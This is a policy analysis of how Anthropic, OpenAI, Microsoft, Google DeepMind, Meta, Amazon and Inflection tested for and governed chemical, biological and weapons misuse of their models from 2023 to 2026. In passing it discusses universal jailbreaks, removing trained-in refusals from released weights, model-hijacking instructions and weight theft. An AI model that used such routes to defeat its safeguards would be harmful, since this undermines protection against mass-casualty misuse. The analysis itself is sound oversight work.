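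The safeguards were narrower than the 2023 plans. Filters checked requests and replies in real time and blocked a small class of CBRN information, while further monitoring and rewards for outside testers helped Anthropic find weaknesses. Anthropic aimed to stop "universal jailbreaks", methods that reliably get past the safeguards and let an attacker extract a long series of useful answers. It did not try to stop every lesser jailbreak, or to hide single facts such as the formula of a well-known nerve agent. This fits its 2023 finding that causing harm usually requires many pieces of information, but it falls well short of Amodei's "never". The measures also left out cyber-attacks, which version 1.0 had included.

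Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems, which make it harder to copy a file as large as a model's weights unnoticed. But it had narrowed the standard that same month in version 2.2 of the policy, effective 14 May, which stated that ASL-3 security did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state.

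*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the company for changing its initial commitment, part of which was to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had technically broken the commitment, since the company had not determined that Opus 4 was over the threshold. Anthropic had gone some way towards defining ASL-4 in March 2025, when it added a higher CBRN threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

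### The end of the pledge to pause

Anthropic dropped the original pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes that pledge as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

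The new policy relies more on disclosure. Anthropic now publishes roadmaps that set safety goals, as well as Risk Reports that estimate the risk from all its released models, and the policy provides for external review. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes the AI Safety Levels only in the title of an appendix. Another appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

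When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it said it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years. It wanted to reinforce what had worked, improve the rest, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from hard commitments. He argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones.

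Version 1.0 supports him on the first point more than on the second. It let the board change the policy, so anyone who read it as unbreakable was mistaken. But its emergency clause described a rogue actor about to cause a global catastrophe, which is a much more extreme situation than competitors lacking similar policies. Anthropic had also told the UK that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally", and had written that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable. A reader in October 2023 could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic would pause even if its competitors did not.

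A pause by one careful company may do little good if less careful ones carry on. That is a serious argument for the change, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. In April 2026 the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but this is not a commitment that outsiders can hold it to.

The weapons thresholds remain, and they now include chemical weapons by name. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, label the chemical and biological thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, and CB-2 concerns novel weapons. On 26 May 2026 the company revised CB-2 to "better track the threat model of concern". Two weeks later, *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concluded that CB-2 had not been crossed, even though Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That finding sounds close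 to the March 2025 threshold for help to state programmes, so the judgement on CB-2 now seems to depend largely on what counts as novel. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists a further revision, version 3.4, dated 8 July.

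## What did OpenAI and Microsoft report about testing for weapons risks?

OpenAI gave the UK results from testing whether two of its models, GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3, could help with CBRN weapons, rather than a policy like Anthropic's on what it would do about a dangerous model. It did not yet have such a policy in October 2023. Microsoft, which built products on OpenAI's models, asked readers to take the two companies' answers together but reported no weapons tests of its own.

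### GPT-4 against search engines

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked outside red teamers to test whether the model could help someone develop nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI wrote that the testing covered "four dual-use domains", meaning fields in which the same knowledge has peaceful and military uses. It did not name the domains, but they almost certainly correspond to these four types of weapon.

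The red teamers chose a set of questions and researched them with both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. They finished sooner with GPT-4, in some cases saving several hours without losing accuracy. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough for someone to obtain a weapon, but could change the information available to someone trying to get one. It thought the main danger was that GPT-4 could produce public but hard-to-find information and compile it in a form non-experts would understand.

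This was a direct attempt to measure uplift, and Anthropic had not yet run such a comparison when it described its own red teaming in July 2023. The result is also believable, since people mostly used GPT-4 to find and explain scattered information.

The conclusion that GPT-4 was "insufficient" is much less useful. Nobody can make a weapon with only a chatbot or a good textbook, because making one also takes materials, equipment and practice. The conclusion would still be true of a far more dangerous model, so it can't help anyone decide when a model is too dangerous to release.

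The time saved is more informative, but OpenAI gave readers little context for interpreting it. Saving several hours is significant for a day's research but trivial for a year-long project. OpenAI did not report how many questions the red teamers asked, how often they saved that much time, or how accurate GPT-4 was in the other cases. Time is also an incomplete measure of uplift, because an expert who finishes early is less worrying than a novice who succeeds where he would otherwise have given up. OpenAI clearly had novices in mind when it wrote about non-experts, but it did not say whether any took part.

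OpenAI's answer also leaves out the number of testers, their qualifications, the hours they worked, the results for each class of weapon, whether they used a version of GPT-4 without its safeguards, and what result would have stopped the release. The UK government suggested that developers share most of this information.

OpenAI gave more detail about other risks. It named the Alignment Research Center as the group that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself. After describing the cyber tests, it said that "based on these findings" it had trained GPT-4 to refuse malicious requests and expanded its monitoring. The CBRN passage ends with the finding. OpenAI probably took similar steps on weapons, but its answer doesn't describe them.

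OpenAI also publishes a system card with each major release, and had done so for both models. It therefore did not intend its answer to the UK to be the whole record.

OpenAI has since provided at least one of the missing types of figures for a later model, GPT-4o. According to a company submission in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 outside red teamers from 29 countries tested the model before its launch. For several months, they had access to versions at different stages of training and with different levels of safeguards. The total covers every subject, so it doesn't show how many worked on biology or chemistry.

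### DALL-E 3

DALL-E 3 was OpenAI's first major release after the White House commitments, and OpenAI presented the model's CBRN testing as part of meeting those commitments. OpenAI was concerned that the model might draw diagrams or visual instructions that would help someone make or acquire a weapon. Staff tested the model, and outside experts from a range of industries had early access to it.

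The red teamers again covered four dual-use domains and found minimal risk. OpenAI attributed this to the model's inaccuracies and refusals, and to an attacker's need for further access and "ingredients".

Only the inaccuracy of DALL-E 3's images is evidence that the model lacked a dangerous ability. Refusals are a safeguard that a determined user may get around, and the need for ingredients would limit an attacker however good the images were. OpenAI did not say how much each reason contributed. The finding is reassuring if DALL-E 3 was wrong nearly every time, but if it mostly refused, how reassuring the finding is depends on how hard the red teamers tried to get past the refusals.

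### What the original answer called the planned policy

The rest of OpenAI's material on weapons described plans, the largest of which was a policy for tracking catastrophic risks, including "chemical and biological threats", cybersecurity, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI said the policy would cover how it tested and monitored its models, what protective actions it could take, and who would be accountable. A later part of the answer broadens the weapons category to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, so OpenAI may not yet have decided whether to track nuclear and radiological threats in the same way.

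The wording of this part of OpenAI's answer has changed since October 2023. The original called the policy a "Risk-Informed Development Policy", but the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, calls it a "Preparedness Framework". So8res quoted a sentence with the earlier name on 31 October 2023, and the AGORA copy of that sentence differs only in the name. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a long commentary on the companies' answers, quotes two other passages that abbreviate the name to "RDP". Microsoft also used the original name when it referred readers to OpenAI's answer, and so did OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Frontier risk and preparedness*.

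OpenAI therefore seems to have edited its answer after it chose a new name for the policy. The quoted passages otherwise match, so OpenAI probably changed only the name. But none of the passages comes from the account of the weapons tests, so that part could have changed too.

OpenAI preferred its own term to "Responsible Scaling Policy" because a model can become much more capable without getting much larger, for example through better algorithms. This reasoning is reasonable for biological risk too, because a developer that tested only its larger models could miss a smaller one with the same knowledge.

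At the time, however, OpenAI had only promised the policy. In *AI Safety Policies*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues noted that OpenAI had not said whether it would set risk thresholds in advance, attach safeguards to each, or prepare to pause. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* criticized the text for committing OpenAI to nothing and containing no numbers. Both criticisms were fair, although OpenAI had openly said that the policy was unfinished.

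OpenAI had also set up a team called Preparedness, led by Aleksander Madry, to write and maintain the policy. The team would track four categories of risk, including CBRN threats. OpenAI wanted to know what malicious people could do with a model's weights if they stole them. It also offered $25,000 in credits for each of up to ten good ideas about less obvious forms of catastrophic misuse. None of the nine winning entries OpenAI later listed was about biological or chemical weapons, perhaps only because entrants thought these too obvious. Roughly 70% of entrants emphasised persuasion.

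### A private channel between laboratories

In its section on reporting vulnerabilities, OpenAI said it had started a working group to design a confidential way for AI laboratories to tell one another about dangerous capabilities. The group was part of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had launched in July 2023. The working group would begin with areas related to national security, such as CBRN, along with self-replication, deception and manipulation.

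If one laboratory found that its new model could help a novice with a biological weapon, it would share its evaluations, red-team findings and any other evidence with the other laboratories, but not with the public. Developers train their models in similar ways on similar data, so another company's model may well have the same dangerous ability or be about to develop it. A private warning would let the other laboratories test for it without alerting people who might exploit it.

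Microsoft described the same project more vaguely and did not mention weapons. It said it was working with others in the Forum to "scope" a process for disclosing vulnerabilities or dangerous capabilities. Neither company said that laboratories would have to give warnings or that governments would receive them. In a document published at the same time, the UK government suggested that developers give the relevant authorities complete information about such findings, which a channel between companies would not do by itself.

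### Training data and monitoring

OpenAI's section on training data doesn't mention weapons. OpenAI wrote that it removed some material it did not want its models to learn from, and gave hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that mainly collect personal information as examples. Since these were only examples, it may have filtered hazardous biology or chemistry as well. Most of the remaining text is about how website owners and artists could keep their work out of the data.

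In its own test, OpenAI found that GPT-4's main danger lay in public information that was hard to find. It also said that the vast majority of its training data came from the public internet, which raises the obvious question of whether it could find and remove the most dangerous material before training. The UK government suggested an audit for this purpose, with help from biosecurity experts. OpenAI's answer does not address the idea, which is a disappointing omission given what its test found.

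The section on misuse after release is equally general. OpenAI investigated abuse, reviewed reports from outsiders and used what it learned to improve its rules and systems. It didn't say what it would do about a user who seemed to be planning a biological or chemical attack.

### The board OpenAI shared with Microsoft

OpenAI had one formal check on releases in 2023, the Deployment Safety Board, which it ran jointly with Microsoft. The board had to approve before either company could deploy a model above a certain level of capability. Microsoft said the two companies had established the board's processes in 2021.

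OpenAI and Microsoft jointly defined capability thresholds that triggered a review. Their staff then documented in detail how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks, using adversarial testing and outside evaluations where they thought these appropriate. The review also covered what the model could do, since some abilities emerge only through testing. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 was the first deployment to qualify for review. By October 2023, several frontier models had gone through the process, according to Microsoft.

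A board with members from two companies is a better check than a single product team, because one company can object if the other is in a hurry. But neither company was an outsider, since both stood to earn money from the same releases. OpenAI also wrote that the board dealt with deployment rather than earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model of a given scale or capability, so the board could not have ordered the kind of pause in training that Anthropic had promised.

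The public parts of the two answers don't connect the board to weapons. Neither company published the thresholds or said whether they included help with biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI listed the features that the board shared with responsible scaling policies: a focus on the most capable systems, a strong emphasis on adversarial testing, and attention to alignment, or whether a model does what its developers intend. The list did not include misuse. The board very probably saw the CBRN results when it reviewed GPT-4, since OpenAI had them before release, but this is an inference.

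### Microsoft's one sentence on biosecurity

Only one sentence in Microsoft's 24-page answer concerns chemical or biological misuse. Microsoft was building up its capacity to have independent experts red-team "new and highly capable" models that it might train itself. It said their tests would cover dangerous capabilities, "including related to biosecurity and cybersecurity", but did not mention chemical weapons.

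The promise covered only future models that Microsoft trained, so it didn't apply to GPT-4, which was already running in Microsoft's Bing Chat and on its Azure cloud service. Matthew Gray, whose comments So8res published with his own, wrote that Microsoft "never once brings up biorisks". That is slightly too harsh, but the sentence containing the promise is easy to miss.

Microsoft described its other testing at length. Its red team might look for harmful content, leaks of personal information and hidden instructions that hijack a model. Its examples of systematic measurement included checking whether a model's answers matched their sources and addressed the question. In its covering post, Microsoft said its red team had built on OpenAI's testing of DALL-E 3 when it examined Bing Image Creator, but did not say whether that work included CBRN.

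The request to read the two answers together is sensible in principle, because OpenAI made the model and knew most about its underlying abilities, while Microsoft knew how its own customers used it. Microsoft also said that it reviewed the safety of each product separately, after the joint board had reviewed the model. But even read together, the two answers leave a gap on weapons risks.

Neither company reported a CBRN test of Bing Chat, which combined GPT-4 with a search engine. OpenAI had compared GPT-4 with search engines, but Bing Chat gave users both the model's explanations and current web pages. That combination might have given more uplift than GPT-4 alone, or less if Microsoft's filters worked well. The UK government's document recommended particular attention to models combined with other tools, and Bing Chat was a widely available example.

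Some of Microsoft's general safeguards would still have made misuse harder. Filters checked users' prompts and the model's replies, and Bing Chat limited the number of exchanges in a session. On Azure, Microsoft looked for patterns of repeated abuse and stored prompts and replies for up to 30 days. Customers could ask to have this monitoring switched off if they met eligibility criteria and attested that they would keep to specified uses. Microsoft also supported licensing for highly capable models, under which developers would share information about their evaluations with regulators. This would have been a stronger outside check than anything either company offered voluntarily.

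Microsoft published its own thresholds in February 2025 in its Frontier Governance Framework. The framework tracks three dangers: CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. The CBRN test is whether a model could give significant uplift to someone seeking to develop and use such a weapon. Microsoft also promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. This went much further than its earlier single sentence about future red teaming, although the word "significant" leaves Microsoft about as much discretion as it gave Anthropic.

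### OpenAI's four levels of CBRN risk

On 18 December 2023, less than eight weeks after its answer to the UK, OpenAI (2023) published the policy it had promised, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The company would score its models on four kinds of risk, including CBRN, and the scores would affect release and further development.

| CBRN risk | What the model can do | Consequence if the model still has this score after safeguards |
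|---|---|---|
| Low | Give information about as useful as textbooks and search engines | OpenAI may release it |
| Medium | Meaningfully improve an existing expert's ability to create a known threat | OpenAI may release it |
| High | Enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or meaningfully help someone with basic training to create a threat | OpenAI may develop it further but not release it |
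| Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, help anyone to create a known one, or complete the whole process through connected equipment without human intervention | OpenAI may neither release it nor develop it further |

Unlike the October answer, these definitions specify whom the model would have to help and with what. OpenAI gave an introductory undergraduate biology course as its example of basic training, and Anthropic adopted a similar standard about ten months later. OpenAI also said that biological and chemical weapons deserve particular attention within CBRN because their material requirements are less demanding, so wider access to knowledge could matter more.

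The phrase "meaningfully improved" is still open to argument. For cyber-attacks, OpenAI suggested that a model might count as medium risk if it saved operators more than half their time on important tasks. It gave no equivalent figure for CBRN, even though its test of GPT-4 had measured how long people took to finish their research.

It is unclear whether GPT-4 would have scored low or medium. OpenAI included a medium level because it thought models might let people learn critical information faster than existing resources do, which is very close to what the red teamers had found. But faster research alone did not meet the definition of medium risk, which required the model to improve an expert's ability to create a threat. The score would not have affected the release, because OpenAI could deploy models at either level.

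The framework also filled some gaps in the account of testing. OpenAI would run evaluations before, during and after training, and whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic advance. It would test versions without safeguards, including ones its staff had fine-tuned for the particular kind of misuse being tested. Poor performance under these demanding conditions would be much better evidence of safety than DALL-E 3's refusals were.

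*OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed the structure but objected that the high and critical thresholds were "way too high". The objection is partly justified for CBRN, because OpenAI could keep developing a model that could help a biology student create a known weapon, as long as it did not release the model. OpenAI would presumably reply that an unreleased model harms nobody if it is secure, and it did promise to match its security to any high or critical score a model received before safeguards were applied. It also called its thresholds speculative and expected to refine them.

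Another problem was that OpenAI's rule on development used the score after safeguards. A model with "critical" knowledge might score only "high" once OpenAI had trained it to refuse, so development could continue, but someone who stole the weights could remove the refusals. Anthropic had avoided this problem by basing its AI Safety Levels on a model's underlying abilities, whereas OpenAI relied on security to contain the problem.

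OpenAI kept the decisions inside the company. It created a Safety Advisory Group from its own staff to review the evidence and advise its leaders. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported that the chief executive would make the day-to-day decisions and that the board would be informed.

### The 2025 revision and the first "High" designation

Before the Paris summit of February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) cited the framework as progress on what the company had promised at Bletchley and Seoul. OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025.

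OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* relies less on scores after safeguards. OpenAI promised not to deploy a model that reached a High capability threshold until it had "sufficiently minimized" the model's associated risks. For a model that reached a Critical threshold, it would also require safeguards during development, whether or not it planned a release. This change deals with the problem of a dangerous model that appears safe only because it refuses harmful requests. But the 2023 version required a score of medium or below before release, while the new one requires OpenAI to judge that its safeguards are sufficient, which is harder for outsiders to check.

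The Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leaders may accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI said it would publish reports on both its safeguards and its models' capabilities to show its reasoning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

The Decoder also reported that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as overall risk did not rise. Anthropic had warned in 2023 that comparisons with competitors could lead to a race to the bottom. OpenAI's condition is meant to prevent that, but it would be hard to apply to biological weapons, because once one dangerous model is available, a company can argue that a second adds little risk, even if it gives an attacker another chance to find a weak safeguard.

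In July 2025 ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, became the first system that OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was applying the safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic had given much the same reason for its own precautions two months earlier. Acting before there is proof is sensible when a danger might first become clear in an attack, but it means that neither designation shows that a model had reached the company's threshold.

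In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published that September, OpenAI described its collaboration with the American and British AI institutes, which had not existed when it tested GPT-4. It said it had been among the first developers to sign voluntary agreements with them.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has the same title as Microsoft's 2025 policy. It sets out how OpenAI's safety practices fit emerging laws, including the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI, and OpenAI said it applies relevant parts of the company's existing approach to "specific regulatory obligations". CBRN is one of its main risk areas, along with cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The framework also covers incident response, reports on models and advice from outside experts. The UK had asked about all three in 2023, when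 companies could decline to answer without legal consequence.

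## What did Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and Inflection say about biological and chemical misuse?

Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and Inflection wrote far less about biological and chemical weapons than Anthropic and OpenAI did. Only Meta reported a result from testing whether a model could help with weapons, and it did so in one sentence. Google DeepMind was still developing its tests, Inflection had started an investigation but gave no findings, and Amazon did not mention biological or chemical weapons. None of the four set a threshold for this kind of misuse.

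### The government's questions

Amazon's answer helps explain some of this silence. Amazon's *Enhancing Frontier AI Safety* (2023) begins each area with a paragraph of instructions, most of them requests to "please describe" some part of the company's work. These are almost certainly the government's own questions, which Amazon left in its replies. Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) also refers to questions in the government's letter.

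None of the questions that Amazon reproduced mentions biological or chemical weapons. If the other companies received the same ones, a company that left the subject out was not avoiding a direct question. But two of the questions gave companies an obvious opportunity to discuss it. Under responsible capability scaling, officials asked when a company would consider it unsafe to continue deploying or developing a model, or when it would tell governments about the risk. Under evaluation, they asked about a model's potential for harm in real conditions, including through misuse.

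The UK government asked companies how they collected and managed their training data, and listed privacy, copyright and bias as concerns, "among others". It suggested searching the data for hazardous biology only in its own document on 27 October, after most companies had probably finished writing. OpenAI and the four companies here are therefore easier to excuse for not discussing hazardous biology in their answers on training data.

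### Google DeepMind's tests in preparation

Google DeepMind's answer mentions chemical weapons once, in the introduction, where the company wrote that researchers thought future AI systems could plausibly develop weapons, such as biological or chemical ones, or help people do so. The company treated this as a problem for the next generation of models, and thought the methods it was preparing were unlikely to be needed for existing ones.

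Participants at the summit were slightly more worried about existing models. According to the UK government's (2023) summary of the misuse discussion, GPT-4 and its equivalents already made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to design biological or chemical weapons. Google DeepMind had not set a threshold for when such an increase would matter, so it could have agreed with this and still thought that no special safeguards were necessary.

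The company's tests of its released language models focused on content safety, fairness and inclusion. It was also working on evaluations for dangerous capabilities in four areas: biosecurity, cybersecurity, persuasion and manipulation, and a model's ability to copy itself and adapt. It said in one part of its answer that it was "developing" these evaluations and in another that it was "scoping" them, so they were probably at an early stage. It reported no biosecurity results.

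Google DeepMind pointed out that there are practical and legal obstacles to testing a model's help in a wet lab, where people work with real biological and chemical materials. It also argued that deciding which knowledge is too risky for a model to give out is a value judgement that someone has to make in a legitimate way. This is true, but a company that releases a model without a threshold has in effect already judged that whatever the model knows is acceptable to give out.

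### Google DeepMind's planned risk policy

Google DeepMind was also exploring a policy that would sort models into categories of potential risk and recommend safeguards for each. The process had three stages:

- Before training, staff would assign the new model to a category by comparing its expected performance with that of earlier models, allowing some margin for error.
- During training, they would check that the model was not doing much better than predicted. Some categories might already require safeguards at this stage.
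- After training, they would apply the safeguards for the model's category. To relax them, they would have to go to an expert committee, which would consider test results, red teaming and advice from specialists in the relevant area.

Safeguards for the riskier categories might include strict security, internal review before anyone extended the model's abilities, and records of where the model was in use so that the company could withdraw it.

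The best feature of this plan is that staff would keep safeguards on a model they expected to be dangerous until they had persuaded a committee to relax them. This suits biological risk, where tests are imperfect and a mistake could be catastrophic. But Google DeepMind did not say what biological knowledge or ability would put a model in a high category, and it did not promise to stop training at any level. A council of its senior leaders already made recommendations on whether projects should go ahead, but the company did not say in its answer what result would lead the council to recommend against one.

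Google DeepMind mentioned biological weapons again in its section on vulnerabilities, writing that bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, could cover a case where an AI system helps a user "assemble a bioweapon". Google had extended its own bounty programme to AI systems but did not say whether the programme accepted such reports. Accepting them would take some care, because a researcher would have to get dangerous material out of the model to prove the flaw.

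Google DeepMind wrote much more about the benefits of AI in biology. Its AlphaFold system predicts the shapes of proteins, and the company had published more than 200 million of these predictions for anyone to use. It said it had consulted outside experts about the risks of releasing them. It also expected AI to help scientists design new biological molecules, but did not discuss how someone could misuse this. Because Google DeepMind made both chatbots and specialised biological software, it was unusually well placed to discuss the risks of combining them.

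### Meta's tests of Llama 2

Meta's answer is mostly about Llama 2, a language model whose weights people could download. Meta said it had tested whether its models could help produce weapons, "e.g. nuclear, biological, chemical, and cyber", and that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated".

Meta said that employees, contract workers and outside vendors carried out its wider red teaming. It did not say who ran the weapons tests, whether they knew any biology or chemistry, or what it had compared the model with. Its three general categories of risk for Llama 2 were criminal activity, hateful or harmful activity, and unqualified advice, and the examples it gave for them did not include weapons.

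"Marginal" could mean that Llama 2 gave very little help, or that the testers found only a few problems. The word order suggests that the findings were marginal before Meta did anything about them. That would be more reassuring than if they became marginal only after Meta trained the model to refuse, because anyone with the weights could undo that training.

Meta also entered Llama 2 in a public red-teaming event at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas, where more than 2,500 people tested models from several companies. The event was probably a poor test of whether the models would help with biological or chemical weapons, since few participants could have told a useful answer from a plausible mistake, though it may have been a good way to find ordinary faults.

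### Why released weights rule out later remedies

When a company runs a model on its own computers, it receives every request. It can block a request for help with a pathogen, notice a user who keeps rephrasing it, close the account and replace the model with a safer version.

A person who has downloaded the weights can run the model on a computer that Meta doesn't control. Meta would not see the questions or answers, so it could not filter them or look for suspicious patterns, and it would have no account to close. It could stop offering the file, but it could not delete existing copies or prevent their owners from sharing them. Users can also remove the refusals that Meta trained into Llama 2 by training the model further. TIME reported in October 2023 that people could use Llama 2 without oversight by Meta, and that some AI safety advocates had criticised the company for this.

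Meta's answer contains very little about biological and chemical misuse. Amazon's copy of the questions includes one about monitoring for misuse, and in the same place Meta wrote only "See response above." In that earlier response, Meta described ways for people to report bugs, risky outputs and breaches of the rules, then defended open release. Llama 2's licence included a list of prohibited uses, but the prospect of breaching a contract is unlikely to deter someone prepared to make a biological weapon.

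Meta's security promises had the same limit. The company said it would restrict access to the weights of its unreleased frontier models and watch for insider threats, but these measures can't protect weights it has already released.

### Meta's case for openness

Meta argued that openness makes AI safer, because thousands of outside contributors can find risks and work on fixes faster than one company alone. It said outsiders can also check whether a model behaves as society expects. It cited researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who used Llama 2 to test and improve a draft standard for managing AI risks. Meta accepted that not every model is suitable for open release, but did not say what would make one unsuitable.

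UK officials were more wary of open release because nobody can reverse it, and Meta's argument is stronger for ordinary faults than for weapons. If an outsider finds that a model gives bad medical advice, Meta can improve the next version and most users will be glad to switch, but a person who wants a weapon will keep the old version because it is more useful to him. Outside research may still help with defence, and if Llama 2 added little to what people could find with a search engine, losing control of it mattered little. But the safety of open release then depends almost entirely on the tests done beforehand, and Meta's one sentence about them doesn't give enough detail for anyone else to judge them.

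### Amazon as a developer

Amazon's answer covers its roles as a model developer and a cloud host. It developed the Titan language models, which it was then previewing with selected customers. It also ran Bedrock, a cloud service that gave customers access to Titan and to other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2.

Amazon considered whether Titan made harm by a malicious user more likely or more severe than internet access alone would. This is a sensible definition of uplift, and it could easily cover biological and chemical weapons. Amazon concluded that Titan posed no added safety risk on this measure. The conclusion is plausible for a 2023 model, but Amazon did not list the harms it had considered or describe its tests, so readers could not check it. Amazon also said that it brought in outside red teamers and other experts when a risk required specialised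 knowledge, but it did not say whether biology or chemistry had been among those risks.

The government had asked for conditions for stopping, but Amazon instead listed three open problems: how to define and measure a capability, how capabilities relate to risk, and how to enforce provable limits on what a model does. These problems are real, but Anthropic also faced them when it wrote its policy and still said when it would pause.

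The only weapons Amazon's answer mentioned were autonomous ones. Amazon's rules forbade customers from using its AI services to perform "a lethal function in a weapon" without human authorisation or control. The rules also banned harm to individuals and groups, which would cover a biological or chemical attack without naming it.

### Amazon as a host

Amazon said more about what it could do as a host. On Bedrock, it filtered users' requests and the models' replies, and could block chosen topics. It used the filter results to look for patterns of misuse, and could suspend customers who repeatedly broke the rules. It did not say whether weapons were among the blocked topics, or whether the filters covered every model on the service. Customers using Llama 2 through Bedrock were subject to Amazon's rules and could lose access, unlike people who downloaded the model.

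Amazon's privacy promises limited these safeguards. Bedrock did not store users' prompts or models' replies, and no person reviewed them during filtering. If someone split a dangerous project into many innocent-looking questions, Amazon would have had no transcript to review. It could ask the customer for information, but this is a poor way to investigate a suspected attacker. Amazon also said it would not disclose customers' content to anyone unless the law or a binding order required it, whereas the UK government suggested that developers have a procedure for reporting users who seem to be planning serious harm to the authorities.

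These promises suit a hospital or a bank that wants to keep its data confidential. They fit less well with the policy of Anthropic, whose models Amazon hosted, because it required at least 30 days of records for any ASL-3 model Anthropic released. Claude 2 was below that level, so there was no conflict in 2023, but the two companies would apparently have needed a different arrangement for a model that reached it.

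### Inflection's biosecurity project

Inflection discussed biological risk under model evaluations and red teaming. It was building teams of specialists to test its models. Examples so far included a collaboration with mental health professionals and "an effort investigating whether our models present a biosecurity risk". Inflection said an expansion to CBRN and other risks was "now underway".

Inflection did not say who was doing the biosecurity work, what they were testing or what they had found. It said that a model would not launch if it failed the company's internal standards, which included limits on harmful information. Its safety team did not report to the product teams and could delay a launch or scrap a feature. A bad biosecurity result could therefore have stopped a release, but Inflection did not say how bad the result would have to be.

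Inflection's safety team monitored its service around the clock after release. "Tripwire" systems alerted staff to unusual behaviour, such as systematic attempts to defeat the safeguards, and the team could then block the user. This monitoring could have helped catch someone seeking a weapon, although Inflection described it only in general terms. The company also promised a longer technical paper on safety, and safety documentation with each new model.

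### Google DeepMind's framework since 2024

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, a few days before the summit in Seoul. It introduced Critical Capability Levels, the levels of capability at which a model could pose severe risks without added safeguards. Lue (2024), in *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit*, also described Google DeepMind's early research on dangerous capabilities, giving deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation and self-reasoning as examples. He did not list biosecurity, which the company had called a current priority in its answer to the UK, but he mentioned separate biosecurity work for a new version of AlphaFold.

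Google DeepMind revised its framework in February and September 2025 and again on 17 April 2026. In the current version, 3.1, a model reaches the critical level for CBRN if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". This is measured against a world without generative AI, so a competitor's model doesn't raise the baseline. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also adds a lower, "tracked" level for attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm.

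Google DeepMind now says whom a model would have to help and roughly how much harm would have to follow, which fills the largest gap in its 2023 answer. It sets "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. Before releasing a model at that level, staff must write a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable), and an internal body must approve it. The company also recommends security strong enough to deal with insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

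The framework requires safeguards against misuse for external release, but not for internal use or further development, so the company could continue training a model at the critical level if it judged its security adequate. When staff decide whether a release is acceptable, they may also consider whether other public models are similarly capable and less well protected, even though the baseline used to define danger excludes competitors' models.

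*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomed the tracked level and the higher security standard. It also called the new governance section thin and said the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. The criticism is fair, since the governance section is one paragraph that names no decision-maker. If a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company only "aims" to share relevant information with governments.

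### Meta's frameworks of 2025 and 2026

Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in 2025, a model counted as dangerous only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the routes to catastrophe that Meta had identified. Meta would stop developing a model that reached the critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk.

In 2026 Meta replaced this with Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers three chemical and biological outcomes:

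- people with low or moderate skills gain access to known weapons of medium impact
- highly skilled people gain access to high-impact weapons comparable to known ones
- highly skilled people develop high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities

The earlier framework had limited the second outcome to biological weapons, and the new one includes chemical weapons as well.

A model now counts as high risk if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to any of the routes to these outcomes. This is a much lower threshold than "uniquely enable", because a model can contribute substantially without being the only thing that makes an attack possible. Meta may deploy a high-risk model only after it has added safeguards and checked that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

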